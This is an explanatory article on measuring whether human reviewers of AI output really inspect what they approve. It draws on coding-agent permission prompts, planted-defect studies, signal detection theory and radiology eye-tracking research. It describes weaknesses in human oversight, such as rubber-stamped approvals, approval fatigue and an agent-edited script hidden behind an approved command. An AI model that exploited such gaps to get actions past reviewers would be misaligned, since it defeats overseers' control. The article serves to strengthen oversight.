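# How to tell whether human reviewers of AI output inspect what they approve

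## What it means to inspect something before approving it

Human review is a common safeguard on artificial intelligence (AI). A human reviewer must approve or reject an AI system's output, or an action that an AI agent proposes, before it takes effect. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running commands and changing files.) *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight", as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes. Review protects people only if the reviewer inspects the item, which means taking in the parts that affect whether it deserves approval, and judging them. An approval alone does not show that the reviewer did this.

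Approving a coding agent's commands is a simple case. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer, and in Manual mode it asks before running many commands. One prompt reproduced in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The reviewer can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again about this command; yes, and switch to a mode in which software reviews the actions; or no. Suppose the reviewer chooses the plain "Yes".

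Inspecting this two-word command takes more than reading it. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's own settings file lists under the name "test", and the agent may have edited that file ten minutes earlier. What matters for the approval may lie outside the prompt altogether. Before the click, any of the following might have happened:

- The reviewer never opened the item: they pressed the key with their eyes on another window.
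- They opened it but did not read it. The box looked like the last twenty boxes.
- They read the command but did not understand it, because they do not know that it runs a script stored elsewhere.
- They understood it and misjudged it. They opened the script, saw a line that deletes a folder, and wrongly took the folder for a temporary one.
- They checked it properly, found the script sound and approved it.

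Organisations can have Claude Code export a record of every such decision. According to Anthropic's description, the entry for this click gives the time, the tool ("Bash", which runs commands), the decision ("accept") and its source ("user_temporary", the code for a one-time yes). By default it omits the text of the command. It has no field for what the reviewer opened or read, because the software writes the entry from the reviewer's answer, which is the same in all five cases. An optional trace also records how long the software waited for the decision. This distinguishes a half-second wait from a one-minute wait, but doesn't show whether the reviewer spent that minute reading.

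In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people stop at different points along this path. They gave 36 people short Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks on the screen missed. Participants had to get those checks to pass before handing the work over, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect ended as follows.

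| How far the attempt got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants checked more than the required minimum in 65 of the 71 attempts, yet 43 defects survived. Counting activity would have made nearly everyone look diligent. The proportions are specific to these defects, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The researchers also inferred the stages from what people typed, ran and edited, so they could have missed careful reading that led to no action.

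### Rubber-stamping and what resembles it

Rubber-stamping is approving an item without doing the inspection that the approval should certify, whether or not the item is sound. A reviewer who approves `npm test` without reading it has rubber-stamped it even if the test suite is harmless, as it usually is.

A reviewer need not be lazy to approve something without inspecting it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but leave the reviewer unable to judge independently, for instance because they lack time, expertise or evidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who sees only an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command. If the organisation counts that user's approval as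 a check on the command, it has designed a job in which the user can only rubber-stamp it.

An honest error is different from a failure to inspect. The reviewer who mistook the deleted folder for a temporary one did inspect the script, but misjudged it. The participants who had evidence of the defect on their screens and misread it also made an error of judgement.

A reviewer can also make a real effort and still approve something wrongly for lack of skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is as expected. Such cases can be hard to distinguish from rubber-stamping. One participant accepted the code after running the tests, explaining, "I understood the expected output but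 not all of the implementation". This person did the job if handing over the code certifies that the tests pass, but not if it certifies that somebody has understood the code.

Sensible selective checking is the hardest to tell apart from complacency, because in both cases the reviewer leaves items unopened. Someone who faces a hundred prompts a day, reads every command that deletes or sends data and approves test runs without reading them may be using their attention well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes long series of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Calling a reviewer complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced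 Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out such a standard for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks runs automatically. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and works out the best one, so that an operator's actual habits can be compared with it.

Whether an unread approval is misleading depends largely on what the organisation takes approval to mean. It misleads nobody if the organisation has agreed that reviewers may approve routine commands without reading them. But if the organisation treats every approval as confirmation of inspection, approving those commands unread creates false records, even when the habit is reasonable. In that case, changing the rule may matter more than changing the reviewer's behaviour.

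### Catch rate, false alarm rate and prevalence

The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". For a reviewer who approves or rejects items, three proportions describe the outcome. Prevalence is the share of items under review that are faulty. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects or flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects or flags. Logs usually record the approval rate, which depends on all three and so can't be used to measure any one of them.

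Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 items, of which 30 are faulty (a prevalence of 3%), and each approves 97% of the items. This approval rate is realistic, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the same rate for permission prompts. The careful reviewer rejects exactly the 30 faulty items, for a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. The random reviewer also rejects 30 items but picks them blindly. Since 3% of all items are faulty, those 30 include 0.9 faulty items on average. The random reviewer therefore catches about one fault, approves about 29 faulty items and rejects about 29 sound ones. About four times in ten, a reviewer picking this way catches no faults at all. The log shows 970 approvals and 30 rejections for both reviewers.

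### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, puts the difference between these reviewers into numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI, with the error as the signal. It splits a reviewer's performance into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the person tells faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a fault the person wants before rejecting. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, the usual formulas are

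d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A low or negative c means a reviewer who rejects readily; a high c means one who seldom does.

For the random reviewer, H and F are both 3%, so d′ is zero, which *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes as being unable to distinguish signal from noise. The careful reviewer's d′ cannot be computed directly from a perfect score, because z of 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the standard correction, which adds half an item to each count and one to each total. The catch rate becomes 30.5/31 and the false alarm rate 0.5/971, which gives a d′ of about 5.4, far higher than most real tasks allow.

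A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. If the random reviewer rejected 500 items blindly, they would catch about 15 of the 30 faults, but d′ would still be zero. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 30. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore warns that a test that scores only catches rewards reviewers for being suspicious.

Two reviewers who are equally good at telling sound items from faulty ones can still catch very different numbers of faults if their criteria differ. Suppose both have a moderate sensitivity, a d′ of 1.5, and review the same 1,000 items. The suspicious reviewer, with a c of 0, catches about 23 of the 30 faults and rejects about 220 sound items. The lenient one, with a c of 1.5, catches about 7 faults and rejects about 12 sound items.

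Which of them is behaving sensibly depends on prevalence and on what mistakes cost. If p is the prevalence, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to reject an item when the evidence is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a missed fault)

times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. At a prevalence of 3% the first factor is about 32. If both mistakes cost the same, a reviewer should reject only on very strong evidence. The suspicious reviewer's criterion is the best one when a missed fault costs about 32 times as much as a false alarm, and the lenient reviewer's when it costs about 3.4 times as much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly defines over-reliance on AI as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. A high approval rate is no proof of it.

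Neither quantity measures inspection directly. A d′ near zero could equally mean that the reviewer never opened the items or that they read every line without understanding it.

### Automation bias

AI systems also influence the people who review their output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People either overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) or follow the machine when it is wrong (a commission error). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in 120 senior medical students, who prescribed medicines in a simulated system with correct, incorrect or no automatic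 warnings. In the simplest scenarios, incorrect support raised omission errors by 33.3% compared with no support, and the students made commission errors at a rate of 65.8%. Correct support cut omission errors by 38.3%, which is why people come to rely on such systems. The bias can affect even a reviewer who reads everything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when an AI system announces a "match", it shifts the analyst's criterion, meaning how much evidence the analyst regards as sufficient. Approval fatigue, by contrast, builds up with repetition, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

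### Kinds of evidence

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the fault). The available evidence divides in much the same way. Self-report is what reviewers say about their own checking, in surveys and interviews or by signing a form and ticking a box. Telemetry is the automatic record of what they did, such as time on a page, scrolling, clicks and approvals. Eye tracking uses a camera to record which parts of an item the reviewer looked at, and for how long. A planted error is a fault deliberately placed among the items to see whether the reviewer rejects it.

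## Eye tracking of radiologists and how visible findings get missed

A radiologist's report that a chest X-ray is normal reads the same whether the radiologist studied the lungs or glanced at them, and an approval of AI output has the same problem. Krupinski, an imaging researcher, and Borah, an executive at a maker of eye trackers, put the miss rate for X-ray images at about 30%. Wu and Wolfe (2019) note in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that many of the cancers doctors miss are visible in the image. Researchers have tracked radiologists' eyes since the 1970s to find out why doctors miss what is visible.

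Eye tracking can explain a miss only if researchers know where the missed finding was, and radiology makes that possible. Most of the studies concern lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers. Researchers can use images in which a tissue sample has confirmed the nodule, have a panel of experts agree on its position, or paste artificial nodules into a scan. They can then compare the nodule's position with where the radiologist looked. Faults in AI output don't always have a position. For example, if a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, there is no spot on the page where the reviewer should have looked.

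### From camera to dwell time

Most modern eye trackers shine invisible near-infrared light at the eye and film it. The light leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to this reflection, and the software calculates the direction of gaze from this shift, as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Before tracking begins, the person looks at several points on the screen, often nine, so that the software can match eye positions to screen positions.

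An eye-tracking recording shows the eye resting on one spot, typically for at least a tenth of a second, then jumping to the next. The eye takes in detail during these pauses, which are called fixations. To measure attention to a nodule, researchers draw a region around it and add up the time the eyes rested inside, which is called the dwell time. Three fixations of 200, 250 and 300 milliseconds in the region give a dwell time of 750 milliseconds, even if the person looked elsewhere in between.

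The region usually extends beyond the nodule, because trackers are slightly inaccurate and because people see fine detail slightly beyond the point they are looking at. Researchers give its size in degrees of visual angle. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, one degree covers about 1 cm of screen. Recordings vary in quality. Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, showed 52 medical students pictures of their own gaze. Only 34 had recordings that met the team's standard, which included an average error below one degree and less than 20% missing data.

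### Search, recognition and decision errors

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the missed nodules into three groups. In a search error, the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, or about 3 cm at a distance of 60 cm. In a recognition error, the gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers took to mean that the clinician had not picked the nodule out from the shadows around it. In a decision error, the gaze stayed for longer than 600 milliseconds but the clinician still did not report the nodule, presumably because they had noticed something and wrongly dismissed it. According to Brunyé and colleagues, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

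The clinicians had therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they failed to report. Telling them to look everywhere would have addressed less than a third of the misses.

The dwell time that separates a recognition error from a decision error is largely a convention, and many later researchers raised it to one second. Donovan and Litchfield (2013), in *Looking for cancer*, took that figure from a study of mammograms (breast X-rays). A missed nodule with a dwell time of 750 milliseconds is a decision error under the original rule and a recognition error under the later one. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (2026) also counts a miss as a decision error if the reader fixated on the abnormality more than once, so two fixations of 200 milliseconds each are enough.

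There is some evidence for the one-second rule. In *Detection or decision errors?*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004) found that radiologists looked at a spot for less than a second in 80% of the cases where they correctly passed over normal tissue, and for longer in nearly 80% of the cases where they marked a nodule, rightly or wrongly. A one-second cut-off therefore separates quick dismissals from deliberate judgements fairly well, but it misclassifies about a fifth of each. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) argues that any single cut-off may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

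Manning and colleagues ran the same experiment and got an even more lopsided result than the original. They tracked four experienced radiologists on 45 chest X-rays containing 33 nodules. The radiologists fixated at least once on every nodule they missed. Their average dwell time on missed nodules was 3.1 seconds, about half that on detected ones, and in 65% of the misses they looked for more than a second. The missed nodules were not obviously harder to see. In a larger set of 81 nodules, missed and detected ones did not differ significantly on a measure that combined size, contrast, edge sharpness and background clutter. The team concluded that most of the errors were failures of interpretation, and suggested warning radiologists that the longer they deliberate before dismissing a spot, the more likely they are to be wrong.

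### Searching a three-dimensional scan

An X-ray is a single picture, which a person can look over in half a minute. Computed tomography (CT) produces a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. The radiologist scrolls through them and has far more to search, and a nodule is visible in only a few slices.

Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in chest CT scans, and recorded where they looked and which slice was on the screen. The radiologists fell roughly into two groups. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through its depth, then moved to another part. "Scanners" scrolled slowly and looked across each slice. The drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules, but Wu and Wolfe (Wolfe worked on the experiment) think there is too little evidence to recommend either strategy. Radiologists reading three-dimensional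 breast images combined the two, scrolling quickly like drillers but letting their eyes wander like scanners.

Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules*, had 13 radiologists read 40 chest CT scans to which they had added 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm across, at random positions. The researchers counted any lung tissue within about 3 cm of a gaze point as searched. By this generous standard, the radiologists searched on average 26.7% of the lung, in 3 minutes and 16 seconds per scan. The least successful reader found 47 of the nodules and the most successful found 114. Those who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules (a correlation of 0.62).

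The figures for two readers allow a rough division of the misses. The reader who was worst at recognising nodules looked near 100 of them and reported 47, missing 53 that they had looked near and 57 that they had not. The reader who was best at it looked near 124 and reported 103, missing 21 that they had looked near and 33 that they had not. For both readers, more than half of the misses were failures of search, a much larger share than in the X-ray studies.

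Other tasks produce different patterns. Drew and colleagues found that radiologists never fixated on roughly a third of the nodules they missed on CT, and that decision errors were fairly rare. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (2019) adds results for the colon and breast.

| Task | Never looked at | Looked at briefly | Looked at for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules on chest X-rays (Kundel and colleagues) | 30% | 25% | 45% |
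| Nodules on chest X-rays (Manning and colleagues) | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Nodules on chest CT (Drew and colleagues) | about a third | most of the rest | few |
| Virtual flight through the colon | almost none | most | some |
| Tiny calcium deposits in 3D breast images | about half | about half | few |
| Masses in 3D breast images | some | most | some |

The virtual flight is a film that moves along the inside of the colon, so the viewer has little to search. Three-dimensional images may also make an abnormality easier to judge once the viewer looks at it, because other structures no longer overlap it. The proportions depend heavily on the material, so there is no reason to expect the 30/25/45 split to hold for a reviewer reading a contract or code.

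### Looking without seeing

In the best-known example of looking at something without noticing it, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) pasted a picture of a gorilla into the last chest scan viewed by the same 24 radiologists. The gorilla was far larger than a nodule and appeared across five slices. Twenty radiologists didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. On average, the radiologists spent nearly six seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla and 329 milliseconds looking at the gorilla.

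Wu and Wolfe regard most of these misses as recognition errors. They think people who search for something small, white and round attend to those features and miss a gorilla. They concede several radiologists' objection that gorillas do not occur in lungs. A radiologist looking for pneumonia knows that there might also be a tumour. The experiment is therefore most informative about faults of a kind the person isn't expecting. A reviewer who checks an agent's code for security holes might likewise look straight at a billing error and miss it.

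But people also overlook things they are looking for. Donovan and Litchfield compared 40 people: ten with no experience of medical images, ten first-year and ten third-year radiography students, and ten experts, most of them consultant radiologists. All of them searched 30 chest X-rays for 28 nodules. The groups spent similar amounts of time on each image and were about equally likely to fixate a nodule. But when the untrained people fixated a nodule, they were less likely than the experts to report it. Dwell times on the nodules didn't separate these two groups either, so nobody could have told them apart from the gaze recordings at the nodules alone.

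Finding one abnormality can also make a radiologist less likely to report another, an effect called satisfaction of search. The original explanation was that people stop looking after the first find. But *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* describes one experiment in which people had fixated on about 90% of the targets they missed.

A long look doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, since it can mean care or confusion and the eye-tracking recording doesn't show which. *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* (2025) studied experts who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and found that wrong answers went with longer dwell times overall. For mild disease, dwell time on the macula, the centre of the retina, averaged 1.24 seconds before wrong answers and 1.00 second before right ones. For moderate disease, however, correct answers went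 with longer dwell times.

### Signs of detection at missed nodules

Researchers have tried to extract more than position and time from the recordings. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) tested whether the visual system reacts to nodules that radiologists don't report, in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*. Six experienced radiologists and six people with no medical training viewed 18 chest CT scans, nine normal and nine containing a total of 16 nodules. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules. The team compared gaze at each missed nodule with gaze at the same location in normal scans.

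The radiologists looked at the missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 milliseconds for normal tissue. Their pupils were also about 7% larger in area when they looked at the missed nodules. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort. The untrained viewers showed no significant difference on either measure. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' visual systems had detected nodules without the radiologists' awareness.

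If they are right, the usual account of recognition errors is incomplete. A dwell time of 228 milliseconds is well below either cut-off, so the scheme would classify a typical miss of this kind as a nodule that made no impression. But the evidence is weak. The radiologists may have consciously considered some of the nodules and quickly dismissed them, since not reporting a nodule doesn't prove they were unaware of it. The pupil measurements are also noisy. The average difference among the untrained viewers was about three times as large as among the radiologists, and in the opposite direction, yet with six people it was not statistically significant. A difference of 53 milliseconds between averages is also too small to show whether a particular person detected a particular nodule.

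In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) studied microsaccades, the tiny, mostly involuntary movements the eye makes while it rests on a spot. Twenty-six people, from novices to senior radiologists, searched 148 chest X-rays, each with one nodule. When they located the nodule correctly, they made more microsaccades per fixation on it than elsewhere in the image. The difference remained when the team compared only fixations of equal length, so longer looking did not explain it. It disappeared on incorrect trials, which would make it a useful sign of successful looking, but people who failed to locate a nodule seldom looked at it, so there were few fixations on missed nodules to analyse. The measurement also required a laboratory eye tracker and a head support.

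### Showing readers where they looked

If people miss things because of where or how long they look, showing them their own gaze might help, especially since people remember poorly where they have looked. Researchers have tried two kinds of display. One marks the spots where the reader's eyes stayed for a long time, so the reader can reconsider them. The other shows which areas the reader has or hasn't covered.

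The first kind has had some success. Krupinski and Borah describe a 1990 experiment in which six trainee radiologists viewed 40 chest images, half of which contained nodules, for 15 seconds each and then looked at them again. In one of two sessions, the second look included circles around every spot where their gaze had stayed for more than a second in total. The circles improved performance by 16%, with the trainees finding more nodules without raising more false alarms. A second look without circles made no difference, so the extra time was not what helped. Returning to spots where they had hesitated apparently made the trainees reconsider some wrong dismissals. Kok and colleagues list two further radiology experiments in which such displays improved performance.

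Showing people which parts of an image they have covered has worked much less well. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments with 109 people in total, none trained in radiology, who searched pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, for a faint shape. In the first three, they could press a key to see which areas they had or hadn't looked at, but this made no reliable difference. In the fourth, a grey layer covered the whole picture and cleared only where they looked, which made them much slower and no more accurate. In the fifth, after answering, they saw the ten areas they had looked at least and could change their answer. Accuracy (the catch rate minus the false alarm rate) was 79% with this reminder and 66% without it. But the target was in one of the highlighted areas in only about 8% of the trials that had a target, and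 people did no better in those trials than in others. The sixth experiment repeated the fifth with more frequent targets and found no benefit. Drew and Williams concluded that the benefit in the fifth had probably been a false positive.

Coverage displays can even do harm. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, recruited 369 students, most of whom searched crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures, a tenth of which contained Waldo. When a grey layer cleared wherever the students looked, they found Waldo 76% of the time, compared with 65% without the display. When the layer instead covered each part of the picture after they had looked at it, they found him 53% of the time, compared with 66% without it. Students with this second display gave up on pictures without Waldo after 19 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those without it, and went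 back less often to places they had already visited. Peltier and Becker suggest that a student who had looked at one figure might have missed Waldo beside it, but the display covered the whole area. When students searched simpler pictures for a letter T among Ls, neither version made them reliably more or less accurate, though the layer that cleared made them search pictures without a T for 6.9 seconds instead of 5.5 before giving up.

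Kok and colleagues tested whether either display would teach people to search better. Seventy-eight medical students practised on 16 chest X-rays with a coverage display, a display of long dwells or no display, and then took a test without displays. Neither display improved their test scores or their ability to judge their own performance. Test scores were also unrelated to the share of the image that a student looked at.

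### What gaze and its absence establish

Gaze records are better evidence that a radiologist missed a finding than that the radiologist saw it. Kok and colleagues describe looking directly at an abnormality as an important but not sufficient condition for perceiving it. Rubin's data allow a rough estimate of the difference. Thirteen radiologists and 157 nodules make 2,041 chances to find a nodule. According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists' gaze came near 75% of the nodules on average, or about 1,530 of these chances. The radiologists reported 990 of those, or 65%, and missed about a third. Of the remaining 510 or so, where their gaze had not come near the nodule, they reported two.

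People clearly notice some things without looking straight at them, but the first half of this argument still seems to hold. In Rubin's study, the radiologists' gaze covered 27% of the lung but came near 75% of the nodules. The nodules were in random positions, so a gaze that covered the same area at random would have come near only about 27% of them. Something at the edge of vision must have drawn the eyes to many of the nodules, which means the radiologists were seeing at least some of the lung outside the area their gaze covered. But a radiologist who catches sight of something suspicious will normally turn to look at it, so if the eyes never went there, the radiologist probably noticed nothing.

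Peripheral vision makes percentages of coverage unreliable. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, nodules were most detectable within 3.5 degrees of the point of gaze. In another, which showed chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees away. Using a radius of 5 degrees instead of 3.5 roughly doubles the area that each fixation covers. No single radius is correct, because larger targets are visible from further away and crowded backgrounds shrink the range. Wu and Wolfe place more trust in comparisons, such as whether a person looked at more of the image under one condition than under another.

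Radiologists can extract some information from parts of an image that they never look at. Those who saw a chest X-ray for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, classified about 70% of images correctly. Those who saw a mammogram for 250 milliseconds could tell normal from abnormal cases at better than chance, even when the image showed only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. But when asked to mark the most suspicious place on the mammogram, they did no better than chance.

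Someone who leaves part of an image unvisited isn't necessarily careless. Wu and Wolfe compare the task to looking for a pepper grinder in one's own kitchen, where nobody bothers to check the floor. As people become expert, they generally look at less of an image because they know where abnormalities occur. But in the experiment by Alexander and colleagues, the most accurate participants looked at more of the image than the others did. An unvisited area shows that the person didn't inspect it closely, but whether they should have depends on where faults are likely to be.

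Missing gaze should be stronger evidence that a reviewer didn't inspect a line of text than that they didn't inspect part of a scan. Wu and Wolfe point out that a person looking at one word can see the whole page but can read letters only in a small area around that word. A radiologist may notice a pale spot in a lung while looking a few centimetres away from it, but a reviewer has to look almost directly at a dose to see that it says 50 mg instead of 5 mg. If the tracker was working properly and the reviewer's eyes never reached that line, they almost certainly did not read it on that screen.

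## Eye tracking of people who check AI output

Reviewers of AI output start with the AI's answer, unlike the radiologists in the classic eye-tracking experiments, who searched images unaided. That answer may draw reviewers' eyes to the right place or give them a reason to stop looking. Researchers have studied this mostly in radiology, where software marks suspected tumours on images, and more recently among programmers who check AI-written code.

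### Radiologists reading with AI marks

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice. (CAD stands for computer-aided detection.) Two-thirds of the images showed a single nodule or larger mass. In the first session, boxes marked suspicious spots. The researchers told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI system, but had arranged for them to mark 80% of the abnormalities and appear on 20% of the normal images. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes.

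Gommers, Verboom and colleagues published a larger study in 2025, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer.

The table shows what changed when AI marks were available. The chest X-ray figures cover only images on which a box correctly marked the abnormality.

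| Measure | Chest X-rays (Matsumoto and colleagues) | Mammograms (Gommers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per case | 4.9 seconds longer | No clear change (29.4 to 30.8 seconds) |
| Time until the first look at the abnormality | 1.3 seconds shorter | No clear change (3.4 to 3.8 seconds) |
| Time spent looking at the abnormality | 1.3 seconds longer | 1.0 second longer |
| Share of the lungs or breast covered | 10.5 percentage points more | 1.6 percentage points less (11.1% to 9.5%) |

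In both studies, radiologists looked longer at the abnormality, but the results differ for the rest of the image. The order of the sessions may explain some of the difference, because the chest radiologists always read with boxes first. By the second session they had more practice and perhaps less patience, and either could have shortened their search. The chest study also had only three readers, so one person's habits could have affected its results substantially. The mammography study is therefore better evidence on how much of the image radiologists look at.

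Its radiologists also became more accurate. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a radiologist rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The catch rate rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and the false alarm rate fell from 11.0% to 8.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. Gommers suggested, in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and let them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look.

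### When the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) showed that wrong AI advice can strongly affect radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and were shown ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to about 45%. Imaging Technology News (2023) described the result as a serious impairment "at every level of expertise". The experiment did not track eye movements, but Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the team planned to use eye tracking next.

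*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and their fixation rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

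Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, infers from the eye-tracking data that readers caught fewer cancers because a reassuring screen made them search less. The data only weakly support this. The rate of fixations fell by only 6%, while the catch rate nearly halved. The fixation rate also covers the whole reading, so it doesn't show whether the readers looked at the cancer. They may have looked at it as before, noticed that the AI had marked nothing and decided that it was harmless, which would be a decision error rather than a search or recognition error.

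In healthy cases where the AI had wrongly marked something, the readers' average fixation fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, and their false alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, call this a "quicker, more superficial review". If they are right, superficial review went with better decisions in these cases and worse ones in the others.

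In both groups, the readers flagged fewer women when they had the AI. One possible reason is that the marks came with scores, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35%, 35% and 10% for suspicion. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it unaided, and only two did with the AI. The readers may also have become less inclined to flag anything by the second round. In that case, the lack of AI marks explains only part of the 32-point fall on the cancers the AI missed.

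Averages also hide large differences between people. One of the three chest radiologists in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues went along with the boxes, or with their absence, in 95% of cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the other two. In 12 images, the box for a real abnormality was missing and no other box appeared. This radiologist got eight of them right when reading unaided and two when reading with the boxes. The other two radiologists did slightly better with the boxes.

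This radiologist's reliance on the boxes barely showed in the speed and coverage figures from the gaze recordings. On images with a correct box, the radiologist spent a median of 5.2 seconds and covered 53% of the lungs, while the other two took 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74% and 86%. A fast, narrow search was this person's normal way of reading, even though it looks like rubber-stamping. Without boxes, the same radiologist was even quicker (4.4 seconds), covered less (47%) and found a larger share of the abnormalities than either colleague, though with more false alarms.

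### Efficiency or lost inspection

In the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI support looked at about a seventh less of the breast and were more accurate. On that test set, looking less outside the marked regions was efficient. But looking outside the marks affects the result only when the AI has missed something there. If such misses are rare, overall accuracy can rise even as radiologists get worse at catching them.

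Cancer was also far more common in the test set than in ordinary screening. Half of the women in the study had it. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) cites an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on the gorilla experiment, that puts the rate among women screened in North America at about 0.4%. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a radiologist who still searches the unmarked breast in an experiment might not do so after hundreds of normal cases.

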